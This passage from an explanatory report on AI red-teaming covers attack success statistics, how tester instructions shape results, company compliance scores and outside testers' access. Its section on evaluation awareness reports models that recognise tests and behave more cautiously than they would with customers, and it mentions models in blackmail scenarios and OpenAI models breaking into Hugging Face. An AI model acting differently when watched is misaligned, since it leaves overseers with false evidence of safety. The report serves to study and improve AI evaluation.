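| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

A customer would conclude that System A was clearly safer, although the two systems are equally weak. This can happen in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose judges often mistook Claude 2.1's safe responses for harmful ones, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

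### Comparing one model with another

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of success rates. One, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the two rates must describe quantities worth comparing. Doctors would not compare three-year survival on an old drug with two-year survival on a new one, and testers should not compare a single try against one model with the best of 50 tries against another.

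Their other condition is measurement validity, meaning that each rate must accurately measure what it is meant to measure. The requests have to represent the harm in question, and the judge has to recognise that harm. They recommend that testers define what counts as a successful attack before starting, specify which requests and attackers the test represents, and check the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack method.

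Red-teaming results also depend partly on chance, so a small test can miss a real improvement. Suppose a company's new model cuts a harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Kaur calculates that the company would have to test each model, old and new, on about 3,679 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used public set, it would detect the improvement less than a quarter of the time.

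These conditions apply to comparisons, not to every use of red-teaming. If a tester gets a model to produce a working attack on a bank, that single result shows there is a problem, whatever the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that such findings are valuable and that many exercises were never meant to produce a measurement.

### What a clean result rules out

Companies like to report that no attack succeeded. If the true success rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians find the highest rate still reasonably compatible with that result by setting this chance to 5% and solving for p. The answer is close to 3/n, known as the rule of three. The rule has been familiar in medicine since a 1983 article about trials in which no patient suffered a side effect.

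For 520 attempts, 3/n is 0.58%, and the exact calculation gives 0.57%. So after 520 clean attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 174. The "95%" in this upper bound means that a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time if the true rate were any higher, not that there is a 95% chance the model is safe.

Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 by the same standard takes about 30,000 clean attempts (Kaur gives 29,956). Even at that rate, a product that receives a million requests of the kind tested would answer about 100 of them harmfully.

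A company can calculate this bound from figures it already has. It would be much more honest to report "no harmful outputs in 520 attempts, so a rate of up to 0.57% remains possible" than just "no harmful outputs". Few companies give even the raw numbers. In a preliminary review of nine public documents, Kaur found only one result reported with both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of attempts.

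### Why tester-hours do not fit the formula

Suppose a company announces that experts attacked its model for 500 hours without success. Applying the rule of three to those 500 hours gives a meaningless 0.6%, because the n in the formula counts independent attempts with the same chance of success, not hours. A script can send thousands of prompts in an hour, while a virologist may spend the whole hour on one conversation.

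The virologist changes each prompt in response to the last answer, so counting her prompts would not solve the problem. Kaur therefore treats the whole campaign as a single trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. For a second trial, another expert would have to start from the beginning without seeing the virologist's notes. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the formula in their own favour by treating every prompt as a separate trial.

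If five experts work separately and all fail, the exact upper bound on the success rate of similar campaigns is about 45% (the rule of three is too rough for a sample this small). This bound applies to whole campaigns, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.57% for single prompts.

Five hundred hours of failed attacks by skilled testers can be strong evidence that a model is safe, but readers can't judge how strong from the hours alone. They also need to know how often the same testers succeed against an unsafe model.

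### Common harms and rare ones

The rule of three shows which harm rates a clean result makes unlikely. Kaur also works out how far the result should change someone's mind. For example, a regulator might think a model is equally likely to have a harm rate of 0.1% or, if the company's latest fix worked, 0.05%, and then see the model pass 520 attempts without a failure.

The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean run at the worse rate divided by the chance at the better rate, or [(1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005)]^520, which is 0.77. A ratio of 1 would mean that the result was no evidence either way. If the regulator began by thinking the two rates equally likely, a ratio of 0.77 lowers the probability of the worse rate from 50% to about 44%, so the regulator has learned very little.

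The same clean run is much more informative about a common harm than about a rare one. If the harm occurs in 1% of attempts, 520 attempts should produce about five failures, so seeing none would be surprising. If it occurs in one in 10,000, a clean run is likely whether or not the fix worked. The table assumes 520 clean attempts and a fix that would have halved the harm rate.

| Harm rate without the fix | Chance of a clean run at that rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the worse rate, starting from 50% | Clean attempts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
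|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 0.77 | 44% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 0.97 | 49% | 46,049 |

How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the regulator starts with even odds that the model is unsafe, and thinks releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay. Release then makes sense only once those odds have fallen to 1 to 100. That takes 915 attempts with no harmful result for a harm rate of 1%, and 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%.

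Kaur's "evidential ceiling" is the most that a single result can change the odds within a given testing budget. If a fix would halve the failure rate, and the original rate is below roughly one in 72,000, a clean result from 100,000 attempts cannot even halve the odds that the fix didn't work. For harms that rare, Kaur thinks companies should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur does not claim that a model's help with biological weapons is this rare, because nobody has measured the rate well enough to know.

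Kaur intends the argument partly as a defence of benchmarks, and it is a good defence for common harms. 520 attempts are plenty to reveal a fault that appears once in a hundred, so critics go too far when they dismiss every clean result. Kaur admits that the mathematics is elementary, and the preprint has a single author, but anyone with a calculator can check the main results.

Kaur's comparison between a clean run and a single failure is less striking than it sounds. If testers make 520 attempts to tell which of two models they have, and the safer one has half the other's harm rate, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single failure only if the less safe model's rate is above about 0.13%. If that rate is 1%, both results suggest that they have the safer model, because the other should have failed about five times. A failure that testers can reproduce also proves that the model is capable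 of it, which no number of clean runs can disprove.

### A sharper test beats a longer one

It helps to know how often a test finds the harm in an unsafe model and how often it finds the harm in an acceptable one. The bigger the difference between those rates, the stronger the evidence from a clean result. Kaur illustrates this with invented figures.

Suppose an expert campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. The campaign is then nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one, so a failure gives a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. About 4,400 stock prompts, none producing a harmful response, would be equally strong evidence that a harm rate of 0.1% had been halved.

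Now suppose a different campaign also breaks 90% of unsafe models, but breaks 85% of acceptable ones too. Its failure is much less informative, because it rarely fails against either kind. Five such failures are slightly weaker evidence that a model is acceptable than one failure of the better campaign. A high attack success rate is therefore a poor measure of how good a test is.

A company can check how much a clean result shows by first running the test on a model it knows to be faulty. Kaur calls this a positive control and says that laboratories often build suitable models but almost never report how often their tests detect the faults. SecureBio's retest of GPT-6.2 Astra had something close to one, because the same questions had already exposed the fault in an early variant.

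The rate at which a test succeeds against an acceptable model is harder to measure, because somebody has to decide which models are acceptable. Kaur suggests using a cautious upper limit where nobody can measure this rate.

### Similar prompts and adaptive attackers

All the calculations for stock prompts assume that attempts are approximately independent. Real benchmarks often contain many versions of the same question, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the rest. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group of similar prompts and ρ measures how closely results within a group agree. With groups of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones and the upper bound rises from 0.58% to roughly 2%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a fuller statistical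 model where the overlap matters.

Sampling several answers to each prompt causes a similar problem. In its 2023 model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had produced an answer worse than a standard refusal. It had sampled five answers to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were bad, so readers cannot calculate how often a customer would receive a bad answer.

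A clean result also applies only to the kinds of prompts in the test. Kaur compared prompts from two public benchmarks with 9,089 questions that ordinary users had asked chatbots, and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the users' questions. This shows that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use, but they may still represent attacks, which the comparison did not include.

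The harm rate on a random sample of prompts can be a poor guide to the danger from attackers who adapt, because they keep whatever seems to work and improve it. If one prompt in 10,000 reliably defeats a model, random testing will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every day and share it.

Adaptive testing may also find rare failures with far fewer attempts than the formula for stock prompts requires. Kaur accepts that this would change the limit on what testing can prove, and calls it the most important open question about the argument. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, might be able to do this. But if GPT-Red failed to break a model, the result would be hard to interpret without knowing how well it does against models with known faults.

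### How instructions change the result

Testers usually find what they are asked to look for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, measured how much the wording of the request matters. They first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found that the instructions differed in thirteen ways. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words with detailed definitions of harm.

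The researchers then took five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. An AI model rewrote each one for three areas of risk (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. The same attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each set, and the researchers ran each attack against five target models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 produced usable results. Another AI model judged the answers.

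| What varied in the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the risk | 18.3% for a broad area, 16.1% for a narrower one, 17.3% for a specific harm |
| Length | 18.0% for short, 14.9% for medium, 19.2% for long |
| Examples | 21.7% with them, 14.4% without |
| Definition of harm | 15.1% with one, 18.7% without |

Naming a specific harm raised the success rate for psychological harm but lowered it for the other two areas, so averaging across all three hides some of the effect. For physical harm, 13.9% of the broadly worded attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, the strongest target model, compared with about 5% of the more specific ones, probably because its safeguards detected the subject.

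The researchers also compared the effect of the instructions with that of the target model. Changing the target model typically shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.31, and changing the risk area by about 1.24. For an attack with a 17% chance of success, an increase of that size would raise the chance to about 21% for the target model and 20% for the risk area. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model it tests.

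That conclusion is fair but less surprising than it sounds, since asking about a different harm should give a different rate. The effects of examples and definitions are more interesting but less certain, because the researchers compared instructions that already had them with others that did not, rather than adding or removing each separately. With only five originals, some other difference between them could explain the effects. The testers were also AI models, so human testers might respond differently. The researchers did get similar patterns when they repeated the work with an unnamed frontier model, first as the attacker and then as the target.

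In the new study, Feffer and colleagues call a success rate "uninterpretable" without the instructions given to testers. This is a little too strong, because a reproducible failure still counts as a failure whatever the testers were told. But the criticism applies fully to low rates. A company that reports few successful attacks involving psychological harm may have a robust model, or it may have given its testers two vague paragraphs and no examples. If publishing the exact wording would help attackers, the company can still say how long and detailed the instructions were and whether they included examples.

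### When the model recognises the test

Every calculation so far assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would with a customer. Recent system cards acknowledge that models sometimes recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model then becomes more cautious, attacks will succeed less often in the test than they would with customers. A larger test will reduce random error but won't correct this bias.

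*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) studied the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B, a model whose weights anyone can download, across 500 runs of each of 55 harmful prompts. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning did not mention a test, 79.8% when it mentioned that the user might be testing its safety, and 42.6% when it mentioned that the user might be testing its abilities, such as following instructions.

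If those differences carried over to real use, the model would comply with about 20% of harmful requests in a test it always recognised as a safety test, but with about 65% of those from customers. But the figures show only a correlation, and some prompts may both look more like tests and deserve a refusal more. The researchers had also chosen the 55 prompts because they produced the most awareness. When they gave every prompt equal weight, the gap shrank from 45 percentage points to 35. They also inserted sentences about testing into the model's reasoning to check for a causal effect, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction of the effect, so the experiment does not settle the question.

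There is good reason to doubt that models refuse mainly because they have written that they are being tested. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found a set of neurons (small units inside the network) that were unusually active or inactive when a model wrote about being tested. When they held 5,000 of these neurons at their usual level, such remarks almost disappeared. In another open model, QwQ-32B, refusals also fell, but the missing remarks accounted for only 4% to 10% of that fall. About half of it came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusing.

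This complicates the obvious solution of suppressing a model's awareness of being tested and then testing it again, which some developers already do. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing this awareness in that model led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour. Those increases could mean that the model behaves better when it recognises a test. But the suppression could also have damaged its good behaviour directly, as Feng and colleagues saw with refusals, which would make the altered model look less safe than the one customers use.

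Searching a model's answers for remarks about testing is not enough either. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could partly distinguish test questions from real conversations using the internal activity of six open models. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a set of honesty tests showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal poorly predicted which answers would show it. The signal may partly reflect the style of the questions, since exam-like questions look different from ordinary chat, so it does not prove that the models understood their situation. Recognising a test also may not change a model's behaviour much. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak connection between the two in open models, though it studied behaviour in depth in just one.

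The size of the problem is therefore uncertain and probably differs between models. It is most serious for clean results, because a model that recognises tests could pass all 30,000 attempts for that reason alone. Kaur adds that a positive control may not reveal this, because the faulty model in the control may misbehave freely while the model under test recognises the test and holds back.

Some testers have responded by declining to draw conclusions. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, which included chances to commit blackmail and murder, because the model so often recognised the scenarios as tests. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to formally assess another frontier model's alignment for the same reason. These decisions gave the public less information, but the missing numbers would have been misleading.

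## Have companies kept their red-teaming promises?

Most of the promises were only to do red-teaming, so a company can keep its promise even if the results prove very little. It is still hard to find out whether companies did the testing. Three groups of researchers have scored them, relying mostly on what the companies publish. The scores are therefore fairly good evidence of which companies can demonstrate their testing to the public, but much weaker evidence of which companies test.

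### How to score a vague promise

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments. They used 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoting part of the commitments. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the quoted part describes. The researchers searched blog posts, technical reports, model cards and policies for evidence available by December 31, 2024, and used an AI search service to find documents they had missed. They excluded news stories, leaks and outside analysis.

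Where an indicator depended on a particular model, the score is for the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Meta's Llama 3.3. The scores describe company practice at the end of 2024. These companies have released many models since, so the scores are a poor guide to what they do now.

Four of the indicators matter here:

- **Internal red-teaming:** the company separates internal from external testing, and its internal testing covers at least misuse, societal risks and national security.
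- **External red-teaming:** the company describes an organised exercise and what the outside testers did in it. A bug bounty does not count.
- **Coverage:** the red-teaming covers every risk area listed in the commitments, including tool use and self-replication.
- **Reporting:** the company publishes the results of its adversarial testing.

Two of the four authors independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and all four authors then discussed the other 117. The authors call this substantial agreement, which is a little generous. Companies received about half of all possible points in the final scoring, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The authors attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments. That is probably right, and it means that some of these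 scores could easily have been different.

### Red-teaming scores at the end of 2024

| Indicator | Companies that earned the point |
|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | 7 of 16: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| External red-teaming | 8 of 16: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| Coverage of all listed risks | 2 of 16: Anthropic, OpenAI |
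| Results of adversarial testing | 5 of 16: Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |

The first three indicators make up the red-teaming commitment, and the fourth belongs to a separate commitment on public reporting. The companies earned 17 of a possible 48 points on the first three, or 35%.

The paper's figures differ slightly between versions. These scores come from the longer version, which has company-by-company tables and gives an average of 53% across all 30 indicators. The conference abstract by Wang and colleagues gives 52%. The longer version is also inconsistent in places. For example, Palantir's total is 37% in the text and 47% in a table. The red-teaming average is more reliable because anyone can check it by adding up the 17 points.

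Six of the companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. They earned 12 of their 18 possible red-teaming points, and the other ten companies earned 5 of 30. Large developers may well do more red-teaming, but they also publish long technical reports in which a researcher can find evidence of it, and the scores don't show how much each explains the gap.

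Some of the other companies had less to test. Wang and colleagues gave Palantir full marks for protecting model weights because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. They still gave it zero on all three red-teaming indicators. Those zeros can be defended, since the commitment covers "models or systems" and Palantir sells systems. But they mean something different from the zeros of a company that trains a powerful model and publishes nothing about red-teaming it.

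### A zero does not mean no testing

IBM received a point for publishing its red-teaming results but none for internal or external red-teaming, although it had recruited staff volunteers to attack its models and hired an outside firm to do the same. It missed those points because it had not shown that the volunteers covered the required risks and had not described how the outside firm worked.

Wang and colleagues record several similar cases in their appendix. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones but scored zero on both indicators. Adobe red-teamed its image generator Firefly, but the researchers could not tell which risks the exercise covered. Apple described manual and automated attacks involving employees and outsiders but also gave too little detail. Inflection had commissioned outside experts but published nothing more about their work.

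The researchers also made what looks like a mistake about Amazon. They found "no relevant evidence" of external red-teaming, but elsewhere in the same table they note that Amazon reported using it. Amazon may still have deserved a zero, because it needed to describe the exercise, not just mention it. But a reader who saw only the first entry would think Amazon hadn't reported any external red-teaming.

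Microsoft's red-teaming score of one out of three follows the scoring rules but is perhaps the most misleading. Its internal red team had already tested more than 100 products. Microsoft lost the point for external testing because it had not made clear whether outside experts had attacked its models. It lost the point for coverage because the framework for PyRIT, its testing tool, did not include self-replication.

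### A one can rest on very little

Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned their external red-teaming points by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event in 2023. One event is weak evidence of the detailed testing regime they had promised, and it could not have tested models released in 2024, such as Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B.

Other points rest on a company's description of its own work. Amazon earned the internal point by describing how its staff attack its models by hand, and OpenAI earned the external one by launching a network of outside experts. These statements may be accurate, but the researchers had no way to check them, so a company that exaggerated would have scored as well as one that told the truth.

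Anthropic's point for covering every listed risk is also open to question. The researchers say they awarded it because Anthropic had red-teamed for national security, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for "trust and safety". That description leaves out tool use and self-replication, and Amazon and Meta lost the same point because of those two gaps. Elsewhere the researchers credit Anthropic with reporting tests of autonomous replication, so it may have deserved the point, but they do not seem to have been equally strict with every company.

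The average depends heavily on how much evidence a scorer requires. If companies only had to say that they had tested their models, five more would earn the internal point and five more would earn the external one, raising the average from 35% to 56%. If taking part in the 2023 event didn't count, the average would fall to 27%. Anthropic and OpenAI would rank first in both cases.

### The case for scoring disclosure

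Wang and colleagues accept that companies may have kept promises without publishing evidence, and that only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. They defend their method by arguing that the companies made these commitments publicly, to great attention, and have said they support transparency. They also think the method is fair because each company decides what to publish and so controls its own score. They believe most companies could disclose more without harming their finances, reputation or security.

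This is a good defence of the scores as a measure of accountability. If a company makes a public promise and then gives the public no way to tell whether it has kept it, a low score is reasonable. However, a low score does not justify saying that the company broke its promise to test. The paper's title refers to whether companies "make good" on their commitments, but its data cover only whether they have shown that they do.

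The researchers did not ask the companies for further evidence, but some had already given accounts to MIT Technology Review. The magazine contacted the seven original signatories a year after they signed, and all except Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues report that the magazine found more evidence of progress on technical measures such as red-teaming than on public reporting. This is some reassurance, although the replies were again the companies' own statements.

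At least eight companies have published information about how they met the commitments, but the researchers did not always accept it. Salesforce, for example, credited itself with encouraging outsiders to report flaws through a bug bounty, but did not specify that the bounty covered its AI systems. The researchers preferred Anthropic's approach, a web page that lists each commitment beside what the company says it has done to meet it. The page gives critics specific claims to check, though it does not prove that Anthropic did the work.

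### When silence is the breach

Missing evidence matters more when a company promised to publish it. The 16 White House signatories promised to report the results of adversarial testing, but Wang and colleagues found no such results from 11 of them. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta had described their methods but not their results. Cohere had published results from a test for toxic and biased language, which did not count because the test did not involve attacking the model.

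These companies cannot defend themselves by saying they have the results in private, because they promised more than private results. They could argue instead that the reporting promise did not apply. It covers only sufficiently powerful new models, and the researchers scored each company's flagship without first deciding whether it was within that scope. Meta, for example, could argue that Llama 3.3 did not beat the best models of its day and so required no report. The 11 zeros are therefore the strongest evidence in the study that companies broke a promise, but they do not quite prove it.

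A clearer case is the Seoul commitments of 2024, whose signatories promised to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues list six that had not done so: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. An unpublished framework would not meet the commitment. However, the six may still have red-teamed their models.

Stelling and colleagues also criticise xAI for releasing Grok 4 without its model card, although xAI's draft framework committed the company to sharing test results. The final version appeared only in August 2025, a month after the model. The framework's draft status would be a weak excuse, since a company that publishes a draft promise presumably wants people to believe it.

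### The 2026 safety index

The most recent of the three assessments is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, particularly from AI. The institute collected evidence on nine companies until June 3, 2026, and sent them a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai returned. Seven experts then graded each company from A to F in six areas, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute published the average grades but kept each expert's grades confidential.

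The area closest to red-teaming is Risk Assessment, which concerns the testing that companies have carried out on their current flagship models, not what they have promised. It has six indicators:

| Internal testing | External testing |
|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Independent review of the company's safety evaluations |
| Efforts to draw out a model's full capabilities | Safety testing by outsiders before release |
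| Trials of how much a model helps people do harm | Bug bounties |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, but the institute names OpenAI as the leader in this area because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. Meta received a D+ and xAI a D-, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed. One complaint was that xAI had published no data on whether its models could do AI research.

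The experts could consider how good the testing was as well as whether it existed, so their grades are more useful in that respect than Wang and colleagues' scores. They are less useful for checking a particular claim, because the panel graded Risk Assessment as a whole. External testing has no separate grade, and none of the six indicators is about red-teaming alone. A company could get a C+ for excellent capability tests even if the attacks used to test its safeguards were weak.

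The overall grades, which attract most of the attention, are an even weaker measure of red-teaming. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. But those grades also reflect military contracts and whistleblowing policies, and two of the 37 indicators are whether a company endorsed a 2025 public statement on superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's own survey.

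A company can also get an F in the index without breaking a promise, because the experts graded companies against absolute standards, regardless of what each had agreed to do. Alibaba and DeepSeek, for example, never signed the Seoul commitments. Alibaba did sign the Chinese industry pledge to have experts red-team models before release, but the institute does not include that pledge among the voluntary commitments it tracks.

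The evidence also predates some of the most important events of 2026. The experts graded OpenAI before its models broke into Hugging Face in July, which might have lowered its grade, and before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, which might have raised it.

### Where the rankings agree and conflict

In late 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the organisation SaferAI, assessed only the text of companies' safety frameworks. They reasoned that a framework is a continuing commitment, while a model card may record something a company did once. For example, they note that Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022. If its current framework doesn't include the practice, outsiders can't tell whether it has continued or was an experiment that ended.

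The table below shows their scores alongside Wang and colleagues' red-teaming points and the index's Risk Assessment grades. A dash means the researchers did not assess the company.

| Company | Red-teaming points, end of 2024 | Safety framework score, 2025 | Risk Assessment grade, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 of 3 | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 3 of 3 | 33% | C+ |
| Google | 2 of 3 | 20% | C+ |
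| Meta | 2 of 3 | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 2 of 3 | 16% | – |
| Amazon | 1 of 3 | 18% | – |
| Microsoft | 1 of 3 | 18% | – |
| Cohere | 1 of 3 | 8% | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | D- |

Anthropic and OpenAI are at or near the top of every list. The three groups asked different questions, so their agreement gives the rankings some support. That support would be stronger if they had also used different kinds of evidence, because a company that writes clearly and at length about its safety work will tend to do well with all three.

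Stelling and colleagues rank Meta one percentage point above Google DeepMind, but Google DeepMind is well ahead in the index. They explain that Meta made more explicit commitments in its framework, whereas Google DeepMind used phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Other assessors also count research and model cards, which favour Google DeepMind. The rankings could both be right if Meta makes firmer promises but Google DeepMind does more testing.

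xAI is a sharper example. For identifying risks, its framework scored 22%, the same as Google DeepMind's and three times Microsoft's 7%. It was one of only two companies to publish concrete scenarios of how a disaster might happen. Yet the index's reviewers saw no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. A company can write a thoughtful description of bioweapon risk without employing many people to test for it. Microsoft, with a low score and a busy red team, seems to have the opposite problem.

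G42, which neither of the other studies assessed, received the third-highest framework score, 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. They publish the reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism, but this result deserves more caution than the others.

The framework scores are most useful for showing what companies have avoided promising. None of the twelve set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. All twelve scored zero for committing to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. None scored above 10% for using red-teamers' findings to update its analysis of how harm might occur. A clean record of compliance would not be very impressive, partly because companies cannot break promises they have not made.

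### Have companies weakened their duty to test?

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approach a dangerous limit. Withdrawing such a pledge does not break a promise to red-team, because the pledge governs what a company does after a bad test result, and the company can keep testing as before. In its summary of these retreats, the institute does not identify any company that dropped a duty to red-team.

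Frameworks change quickly, so scores for them can become outdated. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's May 2025 policy a score of 34%, but Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. The score therefore does not apply to the company's current promises.

xAI came closest to weakening a testing standard. Its draft framework included specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI removed those thresholds from the final framework. It could still run the same tests, but outsiders no longer had a published standard for judging the results. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute was complaining that xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

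## What can invited outside testers see and publish?

Invited outside testers can learn more than researchers who score companies from public documents and can't see the tests behind them. The testers may get access to the model before its release, and sometimes to the company's internal records too. However, the company usually sets the terms, which determine what the testers can check and how much the public learns about it.

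### What makes an outside test independent

Suppose the company with the email assistant hires a security firm to red-team the assistant. The company picks the subject, gives the firm four days with a late version, pays for the work and approves the report before anyone else reads it. It can truthfully call this external red-teaming, but it controlled every decision that might lead to an embarrassing result.

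The more of those decisions the testers make, the more independent the test is. Testers who choose the scope can look for failures that the company hasn't thought of or would rather not examine. If they have their own funding, they can annoy the company without losing income. Enough time and access lets them follow up a strange result, and control over publication lets them report it. A company that lets testers decide everything except publication can still keep the worst findings secret.

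The public rarely sees the terms on which companies invite outside testers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, and can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI. He now runs AVERI, which promotes independent audits and launched in January 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

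Brundage and his co-authors want auditors to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they examine. They also want a waiting period for anyone who moves between an auditor and an AI company, and standard contract terms so that a company cannot shop around for a friendly auditor.

### What testers can learn from a model

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide an outsider's access into access to the model, information about it, and time. They distinguish three kinds of access to the model:

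- **Black-box:** testers can send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning.
- **Grey-box:** testers can also see some internals, such as how likely the model considered each possible next word, or the activity inside its network.
- **White-box:** testers can see all the internals and can fine-tune the model, which means training it further.

Black-box access can allow more testing than the term suggests. SecureBio, for example, compared GPT-6.2 Astra with its classifiers on and off without seeing the model's internals.

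The table applies these kinds of access to companies' claims about their red-teaming. It also has a row for company records, which Charnock and colleagues count as information about the model.

| What testers get | What they can check | What they still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| The released product only | Whether it refuses a harmful request today | What the model can do without safeguards |
| Black-box access before release | Whether attacks fail, and whether a safeguard or a lack of ability stops them | Whether the model has abilities that their prompts didn't bring out |
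| Grey-box access | How close the model came to a harmful answer, and whether its internal activity suggests that it recognised a test | Whether further training would remove its refusals |
| White-box access | Whether a little further training brings out hidden abilities | How the company ran its own tests |
| Company records and staff interviews | How many people tested which version, for how long, and what happened to their findings | Anything nobody wrote down, mentioned or handed over |

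To test a company's claim that its model "cannot help a beginner make a weapon", black-box testers can try many requests and report that all of them failed, but they cannot easily rule out an ability that a better prompt would have revealed. Charnock and colleagues call missing such an ability a false negative, and argue that deeper access makes this less likely. More time and context can also prevent false alarms, because testers can try to reproduce a worrying result before reporting it.

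Testers often have very little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and repairing a software failure could have taken up much of it. At the upper end of the range that Charnock and colleagues describe, evaluators get more than 20 working days, which is enough time to design new tests and rerun them.

### Three access levels

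Charnock and colleagues combine access to the model with information about it in three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it may be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A very large jump in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

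Charnock and colleagues wrote the levels partly because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without explaining what that means in practice. The code accepts "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, and they think their three levels correspond to those phrases. If they are right, "best practice" is the least demanding of the three, despite its name.

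The levels would make system cards clearer. "Outside experts tested the model at AL1 for four days" is much more informative than "outside experts tested the model". But the company still has to choose the level before outsiders have tested anything. If it wrongly decides that an update is minor, it will give testers the access least likely to reveal the mistake.

The scheme is based on existing research, company practice and discussions with experts. It is not based on an experiment that gave teams different levels of access to the same model and counted what each missed, but Charnock and colleagues cite earlier research in which testers who could see a model's internal state attacked it more effectively than those limited to black-box queries.

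### What testers can learn from company records

Even white-box testers cannot tell from a model whether three people attacked it or three hundred. For that they need documents and staff.

When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models, it received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees (METR, 2025). Anthropic later gave METR an unredacted version of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's review discussed the redactions in the public version as well as Anthropic's argument (METR, 2026). Outside review of redactions is useful because the public cannot judge whether a company deleted a detail because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

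METR had less evidence to work with when it reviewed part of another Anthropic report, about AI systems that could speed up AI research. The report relied substantially on evidence from internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, which Anthropic published only in summary. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

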